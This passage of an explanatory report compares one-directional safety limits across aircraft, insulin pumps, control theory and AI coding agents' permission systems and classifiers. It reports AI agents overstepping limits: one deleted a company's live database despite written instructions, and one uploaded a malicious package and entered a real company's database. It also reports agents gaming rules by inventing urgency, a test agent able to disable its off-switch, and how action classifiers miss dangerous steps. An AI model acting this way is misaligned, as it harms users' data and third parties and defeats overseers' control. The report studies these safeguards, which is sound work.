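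The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. But on these points it relies mainly on Boeing's emails and technical documents, so the sequence of warnings is probably accurate. Boeing's reasons for not acting on the warnings are less certain. Hours after its managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not determine whether the employee who made the request knew about the redesign.

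### The corrections

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, airlines first had to make four design changes, including new flight-control software and a working alert for when sensors disagree. The changes to MCAS closely resemble rules on drug-delivery devices.

| Original MCAS | Corrected MCAS | Device rule of the same kind |
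|---|---|---|
| Trusts one sensor | Switches off if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Fallback mode |
| Can push again five seconds after a pilot's correction | Cannot push again until the angle of attack has fallen | Lockout |
| No limit on the total | Stops while the column alone can still control the aircraft | Cap |
| Keeps working after a false reading | Stays off for the rest of the flight once a fault has switched it off | Restart rule |
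| A pilot's correction resets it | A pilot's correction pauses it without allowing a new push | Override |

The sensor comparison would have prevented the first push on the Lion Air flight, because the sensors had differed by about 21 degrees since before take-off. But if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS keeps working with the other and again relies on a single reading. The FAA considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable and says it would cause no more than one push.

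The new lockout ends only when the measured angle of attack falls, so it never ends if a sensor is stuck at a high reading. This is safer than the timed lockout on the 530G insulin pump, which can end while the sensor still reads falsely low.

MCAS now has two caps on how far it can move the stabilizer. A single push is still limited to 2.5 degrees, including any movement after a pilot interrupts it. The second cap limits how far repeated pushes can take the stabilizer from its position at the first activation. The software resets that starting position after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight at a normal angle of attack, so the second cap applies to each episode rather than the whole flight. The FAA does not expect the aircraft to reach the second cap, because the lockout should prevent repeated pushes.

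MCAS's restart rule is stricter than that of any of the insulin pumps. Once a sensor disagreement or the second cap has switched MCAS off, neither the software nor the pilots can turn it back on before landing. This rule would be dangerous on a norepinephrine pump, but it is acceptable here because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* describes the system as good to have but not necessary.

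Boeing said in 2019 that the software changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from happening again. This is believable for that fault, because even without the sensor comparison, the lockout would have limited MCAS to a single push, which the pilots could have corrected permanently. Leeham News also stresses how little Boeing had to change to make a false activation harmless.

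The crashes are therefore strong evidence against a one-directional system that relies on one sensor and has no limit on its total effect, but much weaker evidence against one-directional systems in general. The corrected MCAS still pushes only down, and by as much as before. Poor maintenance and missing information in the manuals also contributed to the Lion Air crash. But the case suggests that calling one direction safe can lead designers to check it less carefully, since Boeing did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor.

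### Two other one-directional systems on aircraft

Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it uses at least two sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation, and has limited power to push the nose down. Pilots can stop it by pulling back on the control column. The committee doesn't say how the system has performed in service, so this example shows only that Boeing knew how to build these protections before the crashes.

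The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it moves the aircraft away from the ground by rolling the wings level and pulling the nose up, then returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten aircraft, including one whose pilot had passed out in a hard turn.

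An unconscious pilot heading for the ground has little chance of recovering in time, though nobody can prove that every one of those aircraft would have crashed. The system also avoids MCAS's main weakness because it measures the distance to the ground and acts only when almost none is left. A needless pull-up could still be dangerous with another aircraft close above, so the pilot can override the system.

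## Formal rules for keeping an agent to safer states

The F-16's ground-avoidance system uses a single quantity, the distance left before the aircraft hits the ground. Control engineers have built a general theory on such quantities, which defines one-directional limits precisely and shows what a designer must know before relying on one.

### A safety function and two rules

A safety function *h* gives a number for each state *x* of a system. The number is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. To prevent hypoglycaemia, a designer could use *h* = glucose − 70 mg/dL.

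The strict rule lets a machine act alone only if *h* does not fall:

*h*(next) ≥ *h*(now)

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes several earlier methods that amount to this rule, and calls the rule stronger than necessary. The rule forbids any reduction in glucose, even when a patient is at 170 mg/dL and in no danger of hypoglycaemia.

The control-barrier rule lets *h* fall, but only by a fixed fraction γ at each step:

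*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now), with γ above 0 and no more than 1

Suppose a pump gets a reading every five minutes, γ is 0.1, and the patient starts at 170 mg/dL, so *h* is 100. The table shows the patient's glucose under each rule if it falls as fast as the rule permits.

| Time | Strict rule | Barrier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 170 | 170 |
| 5 minutes | 170 | 160 |
| 10 minutes | 170 | 151 |
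| 30 minutes | 170 | 123 |
| 1 hour | 170 | 98 |
| 2 hours | 170 | 78 |

The strict rule always forbids a dose that would lower glucose by 8 mg/dL before the next reading. The barrier rule allows that dose at 170 mg/dL, where it lets glucose fall by up to 10, but forbids it at 90, where it lets glucose fall by only 2.

Under the barrier rule, glucose can approach 70 but not cross it. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves this by showing that after *k* steps, *h* is at least (1 − γ)^*k* times its starting value, which cannot be negative. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that a smaller γ keeps the system further from the boundary. With γ at 1, the pump could bring glucose down to 70 in one step.

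Control-IQ's correction doses have much the same form. Here *h* is predicted glucose − 110, and γ is 0.6, the share of a full correction that the software gives.

The barrier rule is the more demanding of the two once a system is unsafe. At 60 mg/dL, *h* is −10. The strict rule allows glucose to stay there, while the barrier rule requires at least 61 at the next reading. Ames and colleagues point out that requiring a return towards safety is useful in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push a system over the boundary.

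The example assumes that insulin acts at once, but a patient at 100 mg/dL may have a unit of insulin that has yet to act and will lower glucose by 50. For this patient *h* is 30, but the pump can no longer prevent a low. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that break no rule now from states in which some course of action can keep the system safe. In its example of a car on a race track, the safe area shrinks inwards from the edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. A pump's *h* would likewise have to account for insulin that has yet to act.

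### Safety filters, shields and the Simplex architecture

A safety filter enforces a rule like this on a controller that nobody has proved safe. It has a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a method for replacing unsafe actions. Some filters intervene only when the system reaches the boundary, then switch to the fallback, which can make a vehicle jerk back and forth. Filters based on the barrier rule usually choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If a controller proposed 3 units of insulin and the rule allowed at most 1.8, the filter would deliver 1.8.

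Shielding applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. The designers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "never" and "not until", and supply a simplified model of the environment. A program works out which actions could lead to a violation and blocks them during and after training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), shielded systems did at least as well as unshielded ones in every test and often learned better. The main drawback was that someone had to know roughly which actions were unsafe and when.

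*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement with a shield that needs only a range for each probability. If a robot slips on a wet floor between 1% and 5% of the time, the shield is computed for the worst case in that range. The paper proves that the shield allows all the policies that meet the required probability of staying safe, and no others.

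The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s, protects a system by changing which controller is in charge. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simple, trusted one when danger approaches. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The module must switch before the system leaves the set of recoverable states, which can happen before any safety rule is broken. For example, a car travelling at high speed one metre from a wall has not yet broken a rule, but no controller can prevent a crash.

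Simplex also needs a rule for whether and when the complex controller can regain control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional design, the simple controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. The paper's own version can return control to the complex controller, a neural network, and retrains it after a dangerous command. One of the paper's case studies is an artificial pancreas. Returning control automatically makes the system more useful, but it relies on the decision module correctly detecting that the danger has passed.

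Engineers traditionally had to prove in advance that the simple controller was safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks while the system runs. They used these checks to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s whose neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. This might make Simplex easier to apply to AI agents, but an agent halfway through moving a company's accounts to new software has no obvious simple substitute to take over.

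### Penalties for closing off options

Nobody can write down a single *h* for an agent with open-ended tasks. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere therefore looked for a general measure of disruption that did not require a list of everything worth protecting. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent's reward as its task reward minus β × *d*, where *d* measures how far its actions have changed the world and β sets the weight of the penalty.

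Relative reachability measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the state to compare it with, and the sum runs over all *N* possible states *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it cannot. (Another version gives a lower value to states that take longer to reach.)

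In one toy test, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, and a longer route pushes it to one side. Suppose there are ten states, the corner puts six out of reach, and the longer route puts one out of reach. With β at 10, the penalties are 6 and 1. If the longer route takes two extra steps and each loses 1 point, the agent loses 3 points on that route and 6 on the shortest, so it takes the longer one. A cruder penalty, for being unable to return exactly to the earlier state, failed this test because neither push was fully reversible, so both received the maximum penalty.

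The choice of *s*′ matters just as much. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as *s*′, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it was irreversible. When they used the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a belt collected its reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both problems.

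Attainable utility preservation measures changes in what the agent could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals that it isn't pursuing and define

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

where *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do on extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The reward becomes *R* − λ × penalty/scale, where the scale is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ for doing nothing and λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose there are two extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action changes these values to 4 and 12. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the value used in the experiments, a task reward of 1 falls to about 0.73.

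Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue a set of extra goals. In one test, the agent could disable its off-switch to finish its task. Staying switched on would have increased its ability to pursue almost every goal, so the penalty was large and the agent did not disable the switch. Relative reachability failed this test because it penalised only losses. Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests when the agent could look ahead using a perfect model of its world, but failed the off-switch test without one. The extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in the box test.

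Both methods impose penalties, whereas a one-directional limit is a prohibition, so an agent can accept any finite penalty without a person's agreement if the reward is large enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids this trade-off by ranking a similar caution term above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. Too much caution can also stop an agent from completing its task. With λ above 1, Turner and colleagues' agent never finished by reaching its goal, because doing so would have left it unable to pursue anything else.

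These experiments used small grids, and relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, which is impossible for an agent on the internet. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. The method raises λ after each bad outcome and lowers it after good ones, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. In tests on coding tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger model that was acting against its users. However, λ rises only after harm has happened, so the method suits frequent small errors better than a single irreversible one.

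### Written rules for language-model agents

A more direct approach is to write rules for an agent's tool calls and have separate software check every call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers a check of whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, the user must confirm the payment. A company could write a one-directional limit the same way, letting the agent revoke access freely but requiring confirmation before it grants access.

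AgentSpec's tests covered other kinds of rule. It intercepted more than 90% of unsafe code and stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories. The robot's success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because people wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of risky code in new cases. *Harness as an Asset* (2026) lists even better results for a system called Agent-C, with full compliance and no harm on retail and airline tasks.

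POLAR comes closest to a one-directional limit, because it blocks actions that are hard to undo. For each tool, a person records whether another tool can reverse its effect. An action scores up to 1 if it can be reversed exactly, less if it can be reversed only partly, and 0 if it can't be reversed. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. For example, if cancelling a booking would lose 30% of its value, the booking would score at most 0.70, so POLAR would block it.

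*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated customer service. The table gives the average task reward without and with POLAR, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
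| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 |

On telecom tasks, the changes were small, with some gains and some losses. Overall, POLAR improved the result in 8 of 18 combinations of agent and task type. It helped weak agents with airline bookings, probably by blocking mistakes, and made the two strongest agents worse at both tasks in the table. The score is based on whether an action is reversible, not whether the customer asked for it, so a correct but irreversible action scores the same as an irreversible mistake. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user to confirm, as a one-directional limit would, but they have no verified comparison for it. They add that task reward does not directly measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

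*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) also gives a blocked agent a next step. It uses language models to translate a company's manual into temporal logic. In the paper's travel example, an agent must check the distance before booking and may not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometres. If it tries to book first, the software blocks the call and suggests the distance check. The main measure was the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly and within the rules in all five attempts. On one set of tasks, MENTOR raised this share from 62% to 77% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 64% to 72% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, the share rose from 21% to 40% and from 23% to 26%, respectively. Agents under other guards often repeated the same blocked call, which suggests that blocking a call without suggesting a next step is a poor way to enforce a limit.

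Blocking can fail more seriously when agents find other unsafe routes. In one of the 38 studies reviewed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but because of these other routes, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The rules are also difficult to write. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main findings their lowest rating for certainty, so later studies could change these numbers considerably.

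### When the way to safety leads through a worse state

An agent may have to take a service offline for ten minutes to repair a security flaw. If *h* measures how well the service is running, the strict rule forbids the repair. The barrier rule allows *h* to fall temporarily, as long as it stays above zero and does not drop too fast.

A better choice of *h* can remove some of these conflicts. If *h* is a car's distance from the nearest wall, it falls whenever the car approaches a bend. Wang, Cohen and colleagues describe Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, in which *h* is the closest the car will ever come to a wall if it takes the best available path. Driving towards the bend doesn't lower this number if the car can still turn in time. The usual way to compute it works only for systems with few variables, and larger systems need machine-learning approximations.

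Neither solution helps if every route crosses the boundary. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid making it, while a penalty would allow it if the reward were high enough. Under a one-directional limit, a person would have to approve it. It would be sensible to approve the whole plan at once, including the steps that restore safety. If the agent needs separate approval to take the service offline and to bring it back, the service will stay offline if nobody answers the second request.

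### When doing nothing is harmful

Inaction, a natural fallback for an agent, is safe only if the situation is stable. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that crashes if the driver does nothing. A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing would not count coffee spilled in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest comparing actions with following the road instead, but admit that such a default is hard to define for every task.

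The strict rule has a similar flaw. If a patient's glucose is falling because of insulin already in the body, *h* will fall whatever the pump does. Taken literally, the rule would then forbid every action, even stopping delivery. A designer can fix this by allowing whichever action leaves *h* highest. The formal definition of a barrier function also prevents the problem by requiring at least one action that satisfies the rule in every safe state, so a function that fails this test is unsuitable even if it looks sensible.

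In the Simplex architecture, the simple controller can carry out an active manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the F-16's automatic pull-up as an example. The equivalent for a norepinephrine pump is to hold the dose within set limits. Software agents have fewer such manoeuvres to choose from, but MENTOR deals with one kind of harmful inaction by not letting an agent declare a task finished while a required step is outstanding, unless the agent has reached a limit on the number of calls. All these solutions require somebody to decide in advance what the agent must keep doing.

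### When permitted steps add up

Boeing limited how far the original MCAS could move the stabilizer in each push, but not in total. The barrier rule limits the total if *h* measures it. If *h* had been the stabilizer's distance from a safe limit and γ had been 0.5, each push could have covered at most half the remaining distance, and no number of pushes would have crossed the limit.

With AI agents, it's harder to know what to add up. An agent allowed to email ten customer records at a time can send out the whole database in batches without breaking that limit. POLAR's scoring has the same gap, because a sequence of 50 actions that each score 0.9 still scores 0.9. One solution is to judge the whole run. *VIGIL* (2026) presents a rule language that can refer to earlier actions, and MENTOR also tracks what has happened. Another is to restrict where data may go, regardless of the number of steps.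 *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called CaMeL that does this by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Long tasks are difficult even when each step is acceptable on its own. *Revisable by Design* (2026) shows that the expected number of actions an agent cannot cleanly undo grows in proportion to the length of the task. If an agent can cleanly undo 95% of its actions, a run of 200 actions will contain about ten that it can't. The paper's only remedies are to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or to leave irreversible steps until late in the task. Dantas and colleagues found that existing guarantees for agents cover only single steps or short sequences, and they rank protecting whole plans among the most important open problems.

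### When the measured value improves and the real one does not

All these rules rely on a measurement or a model, and even a small error in it can matter. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that a barrier rule based on an approximate model guarantees only that the system stays within a larger set of states than intended, some of them unsafe. In the glucose example, suppose the model can overestimate the next glucose level by up to 1 mg/dL at each step. With γ at 0.1, the guaranteed minimum falls from 70 to 60, because the errors accumulate until the rule's correction offsets them. A designer who knows the size of the error can compensate by setting the threshold at 80.

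A safety margin does not help if the agent can influence the measurement. Anand and colleagues found that agents often tried to book business-class flights after inventing an urgent reason for the trip. If a rule accepts the agent's word that a trip is urgent, the agent can satisfy the rule by claiming urgency. MENTOR therefore uses the user's original request to determine whether the trip is urgent, and POLAR reads a booking's state from the database, not from the agent's description.

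Both precautions assume that the source of the information is reliable. MENTOR uses a second language model to interpret requests, and that model can make mistakes. An agent with permission to edit the booking database could change the records that POLAR checks. A one-directional limit on such an agent should therefore require a person's approval for any change to its own measurements, even if the change appears to raise *h*.

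## AI agents that must ask before making changes

Coding agents edit files and run commands, and browser agents click and type on websites for the user. Their developers allow some of these actions without approval and require a person to approve others. Most of the rules depend on whether an action is reversible and how far its effects reach. A one-directional limit depends instead on whether the action leads to a safer state, so the two approaches can require approval for different actions.

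### What agents may do without approval

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, makes the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI makes a coding agent called Codex. Anthropic and Google also have agents that work in the Chrome browser. The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

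| Product | Free | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Reading files | Most edits, commands and network access |
| Codex, default settings | Reading, editing and running commands in the working folder | Editing elsewhere, using the network, destructive actions in other apps |
| Claude in Chrome, once the user has approved a plan | Most actions on the websites in the plan | Downloading files, entering sensitive information, granting authorisations |
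| Gemini in Chrome, once the user has approved a plan | Comparing products, filling a shopping cart | Sending messages, changing the user's data, submitting forms |

The browser agents have stricter rules for a few actions. Claude in Chrome may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything, even with permission. Gemini hands control back to the user to pay, accept terms of service or create an account.

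Some of these limits are firmer than others. On a user's own computer, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system prevents it from leaving. Google says only that Gemini "aims to" ask before sensitive steps, and lists buying something without permission among the agent's possible mistakes.

Claude Code also has an auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on several paid plans in August 2026. In this mode, it can still read files and edit the project without approval. For most other actions, a second AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action instead of the user. By default, the classifier blocks releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk, granting access permissions, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

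### Reversibility, reach and direction

Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode says the classifier blocks anything "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode freely allows edits inside a project because developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to whole folders, and recommends letting Codex edit freely in folders with version control and only read in those without it.

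Few of the rules depend on whether a change loosens or tightens a limit. Claude in Chrome needs permission to change permission settings in either direction, and Claude Code in manual mode has to ask before any change to its own settings folder.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a web shop's tests are failing. The agent notices that the shop's public code contains the password to the customer database. In the table, "safer" means that fewer people can access the customers' data.

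| Step | Claude Code in auto mode | One-directional limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code that connects to the database | Free | Free |
| Remove the password from the code | Free | Free |
| Cancel the leaked password | Probably blocked | Free |
| Create a new password | Probably blocked | Needs a person |
| Allow 100 failed logins instead of 5, so that a test passes | Free | Needs a person |

Auto mode would probably block both password changes because they alter the company's password store and the developer didn't ask for them. It allows the login change because that is an ordinary edit anybody can reverse. But someone has to notice the change to reverse it, and by the time the company releases the new version, it may be one line among hundreds.

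The one-directional limit catches the login change and lets the agent stop the leak at once by cancelling the password. However, the shop then can't reach its own database until a person approves a new password. If nobody answers on a Saturday night, the shop may lose a day's orders. The limit protects the customers' data but not the business, because its designer measured only the harm to the data.

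### Rules that work in one direction

A few rules in these products do depend on direction. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish anything before a review, the classifier blocks publishing until the user lifts the restriction. Anthropic specifies that the restriction stays in place even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. The agent can therefore become more restricted during a conversation, but only a person can remove the restriction. The restriction can still be lost in a long session, because the classifier rereads the conversation each time and the software may shorten it and drop the message with the restriction. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for anything that needs a guarantee.

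Other rules block only changes that weaken security. Claude Code's classifier has rules against disabling logs, setting up lasting access to a machine and changing the agent's own permissions. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex blocks "broad or persistent security weakening". These rules are half of a one-directional limit, because they stop the agent from making things less safe but don't give it extra freedom to make things safer. Claude Code's default rules also block switching features on or off in a live product, even though switching off a feature that exposes customer data could be the safer step.

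Auto mode has a one-directional limit similar to that of the MiniMed 780G insulin pump, which can leave automatic control by itself but needs a person to return to it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In an unattended run, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode (March 2026) describes ending the run instead. Continuing makes long tasks more likely to finish but weakens the safeguard.

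Extending these rules into a full one-directional limit is still an inference from the medical devices. Under such a limit, the agent could give up its own permissions, cancel jobs it had started and make backups without asking, but would need a person's approval to regain a permission or delete a backup. Claude Code already lets the agent delete jobs it created in the same session. The agent's permissions are probably the best place to start, because an agent with fewer permissions can usually do less damage. But an agent that gave up its access halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable.

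### How carefully people review requests

Asking for confirmation protects users only if they read the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99%.

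Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. During a coding task, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own work may do better. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests.

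Users treat plans differently from individual commands, rejecting 39% of the whole-task plans that Claude Code presents. A rejection may only mean that the user wants a different design, but it suggests that they have read the plan. This is another reason to ask for approval of a complete plan rather than of each command.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch the limit off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off all permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A limit that requires approval less often may therefore protect more people than a stricter one that many disable.

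### How often actions are irreversible

In an Anthropic study of how people use agents, summarised by the software company Cosmic, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard.

If 0.8% is the typical share of irreversible actions, a task of 500 actions contains about four. A user could read four approval requests carefully, but probably not 500. This is the best argument for sorting actions by reversibility, which also doesn't require anyone to define a safer state.

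The share of irreversible actions could be higher in finance or sales, because nearly half of the actions measured were in software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. The figure also counts only actions that appeared irreversible, so it may miss some that looked reversible because somebody misunderstood what they affected. For example, deleting a database that is thought to be a test copy could do lasting damage if it holds real data.

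### When classifiers replace requests

Auto mode's classifier has two stages. The first is quick and errs on the side of blocking, and the second is slower and reviews whatever the first flags. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both together. The dangerous actions in the test came from 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

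| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. With both checks, the classifier catches about eight of them and needlessly blocks 40 harmless actions. With the first check alone, it catches about nine and needlessly blocks 850. Catching one more dangerous action therefore means about 800 more needless blocks, a much worse trade-off than raising an insulin pump's threshold for stopping. The share of dangerous actions missed with both checks is also uncertain, because the estimate is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

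In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A one-directional limit avoids part of this problem, because an action in the unsafe direction needs a new approval whatever the user said earlier. However, the user sometimes has to approve the same thing twice.

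OpenAI introduced its automatic reviewer for Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a sample of 10,000 actions at the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

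In tests, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of invented cases in which agents overstepped their instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

Results from real use favor auto mode but are hard to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because an AI model graded the harm, users chose their own mode, and unflagged sessions were left out. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, their rate of serious harm would look lower even if they were no safer. Anthropic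 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The deleted database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published under the name lifeof_jer, founder Jer Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

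PocketOS had told the agent in writing not to run destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them, but no software enforced this instruction. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway's system carried out the deletion without confirmation, and the agent's access key worked in the live environment as well as the test one. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that this resulted in a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, which cautions that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own account.

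A one-directional limit would probably have stopped the deletion if Railway's software had enforced it. Keeping data is safer than deleting it here, so the limit would have let the agent create or copy a volume freely but required a person to delete one. A rule based on reversibility would have given the same result, so this case isn't evidence for one rule over the other.

The simplest limit would require approval for every deletion, without any checks. But developers delete test volumes all the time and would soon approve such requests by habit. A more selective limit would need to check whether a live service was using the volume and whether a backup existed anywhere else. Railway's software would have to do both checks, because the agent had already misjudged what it was deleting. The request should also show the results, because a tired developer might approve deleting a volume with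 a meaningless name but would be much less likely to approve deleting the live database together with its only recent backups.

### Agents that treated real systems as simulated

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. In each test, a model had to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

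In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of the incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a real company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time, and they judged that 79% came from real systems. The original model had clearly recognised this in only about 1% of its steps. Investigators also reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often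 as before.

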